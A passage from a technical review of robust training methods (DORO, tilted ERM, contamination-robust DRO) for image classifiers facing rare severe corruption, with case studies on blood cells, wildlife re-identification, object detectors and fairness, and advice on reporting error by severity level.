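where $p_s$ is the share of level s and $\tilde{R}_s(\tau;\theta)$ is the tilted loss of the images at that level. A negative τ suppresses the most extreme images at each level, while a positive t magnifies the levels that do badly as a whole. Clean images are about 100 times as common as level-5 images in the set of 40,000, so level 5 gets equal weight only when t times the gap between the two levels' losses reaches ln 100, or 4.6. With a gap of 0.5, that requires a tilt of about 9.

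They report that this two-level version clearly beat other methods on data with both rare classes and noisy outliers. Its weakness for severe corruption is that a negative τ discounts the most badly damaged images along with the mislabelled ones, because damage varies within each severity level.

### DORO removes the highest losses first

DRO without group labels relies on losses to find the examples that matter, so it is vulnerable to outliers. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed this on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They trained a small network on 5,049 records by ERM, by CVaR and by *χ²-DRO*, a related method in which an example's influence grows as its loss rises further above a threshold. Both DRO methods scored below ERM on average and on the worst demographic group, and their test accuracy jumped up and down during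 training even though their losses fell steadily.

Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 records with the highest losses under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. The DRO methods became stable and accurate on the remaining 4,049. This doesn't prove that the removed records were wrong, since removing a fifth of the data by loss would also take out many difficult but valid cases. They got more convincing evidence by flipping 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random. ERM hardly changed, while both DRO methods became much worse and unstable again.

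*Distributional and outlier robust optimisation* (DORO) assumes that the training data is a mixture of valid examples and a fraction ε of arbitrary outliers. At each training step, it discards the fraction ε of the batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With a batch of 100, ε = 0.01 and CVaR at α = 0.1, it drops the example with the highest loss and trains on roughly the next ten. The dropped example stays in the training set and can be used in later steps.

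The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group. CelebA is the face dataset described earlier, and CivilComments-Wilds contains online comments, some of them toxic.

| Data set | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments-Wilds | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

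DORO scores higher than the corresponding DRO method in all six comparisons. The largest gain, calculated from the unrounded figures, is 5.7 points, for CVaR on CelebA. The gain of 0.6 points for χ²-DRO on the same data is well within the uncertainty of 2 to 3 points. On CelebA, χ²-DORO also has a lower average accuracy (82.2 per cent) than χ²-DRO (83.9 per cent), although Zhai and colleagues write that DORO consistently improves average accuracy too. Both are below ERM's average of 95.0 per cent.

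DORO reduced the instability, but training still varied more than with ERM. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy under CVaR varied between training passes with a standard deviation of 21.5 points. DORO lowered this to 16.8, about twice ERM's 8.6. The choice of which pass to keep therefore matters a lot. Zhai and colleagues chose by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They tried several ways of choosing without such labels and found none satisfactory.

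### When DORO discards the severe subset

DORO discards a fraction of the data about as large as the rarest groups. Zhai and colleagues got their best worst-group accuracy on CelebA by setting this fraction, ε, to 0.005, and they estimate that the smallest group makes up about 0.008 of the data. Level 5 makes up only 0.0037 of the Poisson mixture, so DORO could discard every level-5 image at ε = 0.005.

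If all the labels in the one-parameter example are correct, discarding the highest losses makes the model slightly worse on the severe images. The severe 1 per cent has the highest loss whenever w is below 0.5, so DORO with ε = 0.01 discards exactly those images. Training on the remaining clean images moves w to 0, and the loss on the severe images rises to 1, compared with 0.98 under ERM. CVaR at α = 0.01 would have given w = 0.5 and reduced that loss to 0.25.

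Real losses overlap more than this. The ImageNet30 classifier's error rate at level 5 is about twice its average. If the highest losses are spread over the levels in the same way as the errors, discarding the 1 per cent of images with the highest losses removes only about 2 per cent of those at level 5. DORO then does little harm to the severe subset, but CVaR also helps it little, because the highest losses are only weakly concentrated there. As the losses of the severe images separate further from the rest, CVaR can help those images more, but DORO also removes more of them.

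Zhai and colleagues do prove a limit on the worst group's loss, but it is of no use for a group this small. The limit is the larger of three times the DORO objective and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where α is the share of the smallest group and σ² bounds the mean squared loss on the uncontaminated data. With α = 0.0037 and ε = 0.005, this is about 57σ. The bound on the mean squared loss by itself already implies that a group of this size has a mean loss of at most σ/√α, or about 16σ. The guarantee adds something only if ε is below about α/9, which is 16 images in 40,000.

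### Bounds for contamination and shift together

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, criticise DORO because its algorithm has no proof that it finds a good solution to its own objective. They also argue that CVaR and similar risk measures are a poor starting point for contaminated data because these measures emphasise extreme records.

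They treat the two problems separately. Contamination happens before training, when an adversary inspects the training examples and replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary ones. The shift happens afterwards, when the test distribution moves away from the uncontaminated one by a *Wasserstein-1 distance* of at most ρ. This distance is the smallest average amount that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. In their main version, the shift can change the inputs but not the labels, which matches the definition of input corruption.

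Their algorithm then finds a model whose worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most an amount of order

$$\lVert w^*\rVert_2\,\sigma\,\zeta\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here w* is the best parameter vector, ζ limits how steeply the loss can rise, and σ² limits the variance of the inputs in any direction. Halving the bound requires cutting the contamination to a quarter. The proof assumes that the prediction depends on the input through a single weighted sum, as in linear or logistic regression, and that the loss is convex with a limited slope. A 28-layer image network meets neither condition. The proof also requires the number of training examples to grow roughly in proportion to the number of input features divided by ε.

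Even for linear models, the result does little for a rare severe subset. Under these assumptions, minimising the worst-case loss is equivalent to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w;x,y)\big]+\rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w\rVert$$

This protects against any small movement of the inputs, but it gives the severe training images no extra weight. The algorithm estimates the averages it needs with a method that limits the influence of extreme inputs, which may include some severe images.

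*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao and Li, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of training a single artificial neuron with the squared loss when the groups are known and the label noise can be arbitrary. The trained neuron's loss under the worst weighting of the groups stays within a constant factor of the best achievable. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses the harder case of unknown groups for models that predict the time until an event.

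*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf et al., 2026) describes the choice as one between an optimistic and a pessimistic principle. Both start from a set of distributions close to the training data. The optimistic principle is to train on the most favourable distribution in the set, which makes sense if the data contains errors that training should ignore. The pessimistic principle is to train on the least favourable one, to prepare for a change after deployment. Tilted ERM can follow either principle, depending on the sign of t, and group DRO is a special case of the pessimistic one. The framework allows different principles for inputs, labels and the weighting of examples, so a practitioner could apply the pessimistic principle to image damage and the optimistic one to labels.

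They tested the methods on CIFAR-10-C at severity 3, with a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Tilting didn't help; its error was 25.3 per cent when they chose its settings on other kinds of corruption, compared with 25.1 per cent for ERM. But none of the training images were artificially corrupted, so tilting had no rare, severely corrupted subset to emphasise. Training on slightly perturbed inputs, a form of Wasserstein DRO, reduced the error to 16.7 per cent.

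The data used to choose the settings mattered more than combining methods did. Choosing the best combination on uncorrupted validation images gave an error of 24.0 per cent, while choosing it on images with other kinds of corruption gave 14.8 per cent. A few corrupted images with reliable labels can therefore be very useful for validation, even if there are too few to train on.

### Telling damage from error

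Some signals of mislabelling come from the network itself. In *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) built image sets with controlled amounts of difficulty and label noise and compared several measures on them. The only measure that rose with label noise but not with difficulty was the distance between an image's features and the mean features of all images with the same label, taken when training accuracy first reached 50 per cent. Combining this distance with how often the network had predicted the given label during training was the best of their methods for removing wrong labels while keeping hard images.

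Their hard images came from rare or varied classes, or lay close to the boundary between classes. None was hard because of noise or blur. Heavy noise can move an image's features far from the mean of its class, so this measure might flag a correctly labelled but noisy image of a frog as mislabelled.

A large model can also check its own training data. In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about images, using data with some deliberately wrong answers. They then used these models to pick out the correct answers from a set in which half were wrong. With a model trained on data that was also half wrong, they selected answers by low loss until they had found a quarter of the correct ones. Less than 70 per cent of the selected answers were correct. When they instead prompted the model to judge each answer, over 90 per cent were correct.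 Prompting had little advantage for the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters.

Information from outside the model is safer because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A *severity estimate* measures noise, blur or compression from the image, without using the label. Suppose 1 per cent of labels are wrong at every severity level. Then one or two of the 146 level-5 images are mislabelled, and the classifier gets about 31 of the others wrong. About 95 per cent of the high-loss images at level 5 therefore have correct labels, so extra weight on them is mostly useful. A high loss is a better reason to check the label when the photograph is sharp and well lit.

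Outside a benchmark, wrong labels are probably more common on damaged images, because the annotators saw the damage too. If 20 per cent of the level-5 labels are wrong, there are about 29 wrong labels and 25 correctly labelled images that the classifier gets wrong. Fewer than half of the high-loss images then deserve more weight, and knowing the severity is no longer enough to identify them.

*Sensor metadata* can indicate how severely an image is corrupted without analysing the image. Exposure time and gain indicate how much light the camera collected, a weather record shows when it was snowing, and a JPEG file stores the settings of its last compression. Metadata can also identify meaningless records, such as frames taken while a camera was reporting a fault, but it can't show whether someone mislabelled a frog as a toad.

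*Repeated labels* address that question directly. Having two more annotators label each of the 146 level-5 images would take 292 extra judgements, which is little work compared with labelling 40,000 images. If both confirm the recorded label, the high loss probably comes from the damage, and the image deserves more weight. If they agree on another label, the recorded one is probably wrong and can be corrected. If all three labels differ, the image may no longer show enough to determine its label. Annotators who look at the same damaged image can make the same mistake, so the best check is an undamaged view of the same scene, such as a frame from a fixed camera just before the snow began.

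## Effects in real operating conditions

A developer who tests a classifier on a random sample of the development data measures its average error for the training mixture of severity levels. In use, the mixture depends on the weather, the light and the state of the camera. Let $q_s$ be the share of inputs at level s in use. If the error rate at each level stays the same, the error in use is

$$E_{\text{use}} = \sum_s q_s\,e_s$$

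and the change from development is

$$E_{\text{use}} - E_{\text{average}} = \sum_s (q_s - p_s)\,e_s$$

The differences $q_s - p_s$ add up to zero, so changing the mixture doesn't change the average error of a classifier that has the same error at every severity level. The more steeply a classifier's error rises with severity, the more its average error depends on the mixture.

Huang and colleagues' ERM classifier for ImageNet30 with Gaussian noise has an accuracy of 84.4 per cent on the training mixture. If a storm or a failing sensor made half the inputs level 4 and the other half level 5, accuracy would drop to about 68 per cent, the mean of the accuracies at those levels (71.2 and 65.3 per cent). The error rate would double from about 16 to 32 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for the other corruptions.

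| Corruption (ImageNet30, ERM) | Accuracy, training mixture | Accuracy, levels 4 and 5 only |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 84.4% | 68.3% |
| JPEG | 85.2% | 79.3% |
| Snow | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Shot noise | 84.8% | 70.0% |

Four classifiers that score within a point of each other in development are 11 points apart during the bad period. A better training method reduces the drop only slightly. With Gaussian noise, SharpDRO, the strongest method in that comparison, falls 15 points, from 86.3 to 71.1 per cent, compared with 16 points for ERM.

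This sum is only an illustration, because the error at each corruption level may change. A real storm also changes what is in the picture, and it can be worse than anything in the training set. *Degradation-based augmented training for robust individual animal re-identification* (Polychronou, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Lébl, Šroubek and Flusser, in which image networks coped with blur strengths between those they had trained on but struggled with stronger blur. If a storm is worse than anything in the training set, the sum needs a term for a corruption level at which nobody has measured the error.

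Development data also tends to be cleaner than real-world data because people throw bad pictures away. Polychronou and colleagues report that wildlife researchers often discard low-quality photographs early, both when preparing data for ecological analysis and when assembling training sets. The discarded photographs are the hardest for both software and people to match.

### Errors that arrive together

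In a random test set, the image after a level-5 image is usually clean or mildly damaged. In operation, fog, darkness or a dirty lens affects every image for minutes or hours, so errors occur on many images in a row.

As an invented example, suppose a camera system is wrong on 1 per cent of images in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, and there is fog 2 per cent of the time. The average error is about 2 per cent. If errors occurred independently at that rate, ten in a row would practically never happen. In an hour of fog, at one image per second, it happens about twice. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that errors within the fog are independent, whereas a smear on the lens, for example, hides the same part of every image.

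Runs of errors defeat many backups. An engineer who adds a second camera with its own classifier might multiply the two error rates and expect both to be wrong on 0.04 per cent of images, or one in 2,500. But both cameras are in the same fog. Let $e_c$ be the error rate under condition c. If the two classifiers fail independently within each condition, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \mathbb{E}\big[e_c^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[e_c]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e_c)$$

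The multiplication leaves out the variance of the error rate across conditions. Both cameras actually fail on 0.98 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.51 per cent, of images, which is 13 times the engineer's estimate. Nearly all of these double failures happen in fog. Adding a third camera would only halve the failure rate, whereas it would divide the rate by 50 if the errors were independent.

A backup sensor with a different weakness helps much more than a second camera. Radar is an obvious choice in fog, which barely affects it. Averaging over several frames has the same limitation as a second camera, because fog affects every frame taken in the same foggy minute. Averaging did help in Xu and colleagues' street scenes, where the frames came from different weather.

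Accuracy averaged over a long period also hides this problem. If the ImageNet30 classifier operates in the storm described above for 5 per cent of the year and on its training mixture for the rest, its accuracy for the year is 83.6 per cent, even though its accuracy during the storm is only 68 per cent. The yearly figure is less than a point below the figure from development.

### Blood cells with four levels of damage

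*WBCBench 2026* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to classify white blood cells in microscope images. The images cover 13 cell types, some of them very rare, and four levels of artificial damage (pristine, mild, moderate and extreme). The damage includes blur, noise, cropping and lighting changes. Mild images get one to three kinds of damage at low strength, and extreme images get three to five at high strength.

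The organisers publish the share of each level in each part of the data, which is unusual and very useful.

| Level | Training, phase 1 | Training, phase 2 | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pristine | 100% | 7% | 40% | 35% |
| Mild | 0% | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| Moderate | 0% | 30% | 12% | 15% |
| Extreme | 0% | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| Number of images | 8,288 | 24,897 | 5,350 | 16,477 |

The two training phases together contain about 2,000 extreme images, or 6 per cent, so extreme damage is uncommon in training but far more common than in the Poisson mixture. Extreme images are slightly rarer in the test set than in training, whereas in the storm they are more common than in training.

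A total of 101 teams submitted valid results. The main score was the *macro-averaged F1*, which gives all 13 cell types equal weight. The F1 for each type runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier correctly labels most cells of that type and rarely applies the label to others. The best team scored 0.777, and the organisers' two reference networks scored 0.635 and 0.643.

The top ten teams averaged 0.98 on segmented neutrophils, which make up half of the test set, and 0.42 on band neutrophils, which make up less than 1 per cent. Overall accuracy does not show such differences. A classifier that labelled the three most common types perfectly and never recognised any other would be right on 85 per cent of the test images, but its macro-averaged F1 would be at most 0.23.

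Rarity is only part of the explanation. The test set contains 303 basophils and 253 variant lymphocytes, but the top teams averaged 0.97 on basophils and 0.63 on variant lymphocytes. Some cell types look more like other types and are harder to tell apart. Tian and colleagues conclude that class imbalance and similar-looking cells, "rather than degradation alone", are the main obstacles.

They also write that every approach still struggles with rare cells under heavy degradation. That may well be true, but they report scores by cell type, not by level of damage. For the rarest types, there would be few heavily damaged images to score anyway. If the damage is spread evenly over the types, the 138 band neutrophils in the test set include about seven extreme images. For prolymphocytes, the rarest type, the organisers ruled out moderate and extreme damage so that at least some clean examples would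 remain.

The challenge also didn't test plain average-loss training, because the reference networks already gave rare cell types more weight in the loss, and most of the leading teams whose methods the organisers describe corrected for imbalance in some way. The winning team also trained on the unlabelled test images, using its own models' predictions as labels. This lets a model adapt to the mix of test images, which a hospital can't do before the first bad batch arrives.

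### Tigers, cows and turtles

Polychronou and colleagues study software that recognises individual animals. The software searches a database for the animal in a new photograph, and its *rank-1 accuracy* is how often the top match is correct. They trained a network on 18 collections with about 13,000 animals in total, then damaged the new photographs with a random sequence of blur, reduced resolution, noise and compression.

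Accuracy on undamaged photographs poorly predicted accuracy on damaged ones. The network exceeded 90 per cent on undamaged photographs of cows, macaques, tigers, and a mixed set of giraffes and zebras. Under the strongest damage, it still reached about 70 per cent on the cows and macaques but fell below 32 per cent on the tigers and the mixed set.

These experiments used artificial damage that the first network wasn't trained on, so they don't isolate the effect of scarcity. The 7,582 underwater photographs of sea turtles are closer to real use. Experts graded each photograph by how clearly it shows the facial scales that identify the turtle. The worst of the four grades contains 1,187 photographs (16 per cent), with problems such as distance, motion blur and distortion by the water.

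On these worst photographs, a network trained on images with varied artificial damage had a rank-1 accuracy about 8.5 points higher than the network trained without it. A version that also used damage learned from real bad photographs scored roughly 7 points higher still, though its different architecture may account for part of the difference. In a stricter test, which matched new photographs only against older ones, this version scored about 20 points higher than the original network.

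At least that much of the original network's error on bad photographs was avoidable. Scarcity may have caused it, but that is an inference. Polychronou and colleagues don't report how many of the worst photographs were in the training set. These photographs made up 16 per cent of the collection, so they may not have been scarce in training. The original network's loss function also put extra emphasis on difficult comparisons, so the network wasn't trained on plain average loss.

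### Detectors that miss things silently

A driving system has to find objects as well as name them. A missed object does not appear in the output, so a road hidden by fog can give the same output as an empty one. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that a badly degraded image can produce few detections or none, while the detector remains confident that nothing is there.

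Researchers tested four recent object detectors on everyday photographs with artificial corruption at five levels of severity. All four became steadily less accurate as severity increased, and the size of the drop varied a lot between types of corruption. The detectors were trained on a standard collection of ordinary photographs, in which severe corruption was probably very rare, though nobody counted how often it occurred.

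They were mainly interested in warning signals. A useful signal is higher for a corrupted image than for a clean one, so they measured how often this was true for random pairs of one corrupted and one clean image. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The best signal based on raw confidence scored 53 per cent at level 1 and 78 per cent at level 5. A separate monitor, which they trained to recognise image damage from the detector's internal features, scored 89 and 97 per cent.

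Real weather was harder to detect. On three collections of driving scenes, the monitor's score for telling heavy rain, snow or dense fog from normal conditions ranged from 64 to 91 per cent. Adding artificial weather to its training raised the range to 72 to 97 per cent. The tests left out ambiguous scenes, such as those with a wet road but no visible rain, so the task was easier than it would be in real driving.

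These weather results concern only the monitor, not how many pedestrians a detector misses in fog. Becker and colleagues say explicitly that a damaged image doesn't necessarily lead to a mistake. Such a monitor could still trigger a sensible response, such as slowing down or switching to another sensor, as long as the response doesn't depend on the same camera.

### Unequal effects on demographic groups

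The same corruption can harm one group of people much more than another. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FairSAM*, trained a standard image network on clean images and tested it on clean and corrupted ones. They used two face datasets, CelebA and FairFace, and one chest X-ray dataset, CheXpert. They call group A in the table the advantaged group and group B the disadvantaged one, although B sometimes has the higher accuracy.

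| Task and grouping | A, clean | A, corrupted | B, clean | B, corrupted | Gap, clean | Gap, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, big nose, by age | 85.7% | 84.6% | 71.7% | 63.1% | 14.0 | 21.5 |
| CelebA, blond hair, by gender | 97.7% | 97.6% | 93.2% | 82.4% | 4.5 | 15.3 |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lungs, by gender | 81.0% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 63.9% | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| FairFace, gender, by age | 74.0% | 56.9% | 83.0% | 62.9% | 9.0 | 6.0 |

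The gap between the two groups widens in three of the four tasks. The X-rays are the most worrying case, because the two groups perform almost equally on clean images, so testing only on those would have missed the problem. On FairFace, which was designed to be balanced, the gap narrows, though performance drops sharply for both groups under level-5 noise. The two CelebA tasks used level 3, so moderate damage is enough to produce a large gap.

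The training data here contained no severely corrupted images, so the accuracy gaps aren't evidence about how ERM treats rare examples. They are still relevant to how much harm the failure does. If one clinic has an old X-ray machine, its patients always get the model's accuracy on corrupted images, and most of the errors may affect only some groups of patients.

Dai and colleagues measure unfairness by the difference between the two groups' losses of accuracy:

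$$\Delta p = \big|\,(A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corrupted}})-(B_{\text{clean}}-B_{\text{corrupted}})\,\big|$$

The paper's own method, FairSAM, balances the groups' influence and flattens the loss, and it has the smallest Δp in all four tasks. But Δp can be close to zero while the groups' accuracies remain far apart. On FairFace, FairSAM reduces Δp from 3.0 points to 0.7, yet the accuracy gap on corrupted images grows from 6.0 to 11.7 points. Both groups are more accurately classified than under plain training, by 7 and 12 points, so few people would object to the change, but it would be odd to call the result more equal without mentioning the gap.

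Reweighting by demographic group was unreliable. Under noise, group DRO raised group B's accuracy from 82 to 91 per cent on the hair task but lowered it from 63 to 47 per cent on FairFace.

### Does the failure persist in large pretrained models?

Most of the controlled evidence on rare severe corruption comes from small networks trained from scratch on tens of thousands of images, whereas current systems usually start from a model pretrained on a vast collection. If 0.3 per cent of a billion images are severely damaged, the model has three million of them, which is plenty to learn from, but they still carry 0.3 per cent of the weight in the average loss.

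In one direct comparison, Dai and colleagues repeated the FairFace test with a small version of DINOv3, a recent pretrained vision model. One age group's images had level-4 noise and the other's had level-5 noise.

| Model, plain training | Clean | Corrupted | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.0% | 62.9% | 15.1 |
| DINOv3 (small) | 88.3% | 74.0% | 14.3 |

The pretrained model is far better in both conditions, with an 11-point lead on noisy images. But it still loses almost as many points to noise as the older network does, and its error rate more than doubles. With ResNet-18, accuracy fell further for the group with the stronger noise, whereas with DINOv3 it fell by 19 points for the group with the milder noise and by 8 for the other.

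*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with many kinds of visual damage at several strengths. On the MMBench question set, low-severity glass blur lowered scores by 8 percentage points, and low-severity *solarising* (inverting the bright parts of the image) lowered them by 5.6. Both did more harm than some other kinds of damage did at high severity. Models with more parameters weren't necessarily more robust.

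For these models, the nominal severity level is a poor measure of difficulty. A developer who assumes lower levels are easier and tests only the top level of each corruption could miss a serious weakness at level 1.

Pretrained models are clearly still sensitive to corruption. It is much harder to test whether average-loss training makes them neglect severely corrupted images because those images are rare. That would require knowing how many such images the pretraining data contains, and the results of these tests don't include that number.

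### What a developer should report

A report should include at least the error rate and number of test images for each corruption type and severity level, along with the mixture of these expected in use. It should also include the number of training images at each level, because without it readers can't tell whether errors come from too few training images or from something else. The table gives an example of such a report for the ImageNet30 classifier with Gaussian noise. The error rates are from Huang and colleagues, but the test counts and expected mixture are invented.

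| Level | Test images | Error rate (95% margin) | Share in training | Expected share in use | Contribution to error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 12.5% (± 2.0) | 36.8% | 30% | 3.8 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.4% (± 2.2) | 36.8% | 20% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 18.1% (± 2.4) | 18.4% | 15% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 23.5% (± 2.6) | 6.1% | 15% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 28.8% (± 2.8) | 1.5% | 10% | 2.9 |
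| 5 | 1,000 | 34.7% (± 3.0) | 0.3% | 10% | 3.5 |

The expected error in use is 19.4 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent on the training mixture. Levels 4 and 5 account for a third of the errors in use but only about 4 per cent of those on the training mixture. A customer with different weather can recalculate the expected error using their own share of each level, which a single average doesn't allow. The same format works for speech recognition, with ranges of signal-to-noise ratio as the levels and the share of wrong words as the error.

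The count of test images can mislead if the images come in clusters. If n images come from episodes of m images each, and the errors within an episode have correlation ρ, they are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. Take 350 level-5 images, which would normally give a margin of 5 points. If they come from ten storms with 35 frames each and ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 19 independent images, and the margin is 21 points. The report should therefore give the number of storms, nights or cameras as well as the number of images. It should also keep each episode entirely in training or entirely in testing. Tian and colleagues do this with patients, so that no patient's cells appear in both.

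The mixture in use is easier to measure than the error, because it doesn't require labels. A severity monitor running on the live camera can estimate it, with a correction for the monitor's own mistakes. If the monitor flags a fraction h of severe images and a fraction f of the others, and it flags a fraction r of all images, then the severe share is

$$q = \frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

With h = 90 per cent, f = 5 per cent and r = 8 per cent, the severe share is about 3.5 per cent, less than half the raw flag rate. The estimate needs repeating when the season or the camera changes. Becker and colleagues warn that a change of camera may also require recalibrating the monitor.

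Finally, the report should state the error during the worst period the system is likely to face, and how long that period lasts. Suppose an operator can accept an error rate of 20 per cent. The ImageNet30 classifier's average error over the year stays within that limit until storms take up about 27 per cent of the time, but its error during any single storm exceeds the limit from the start.
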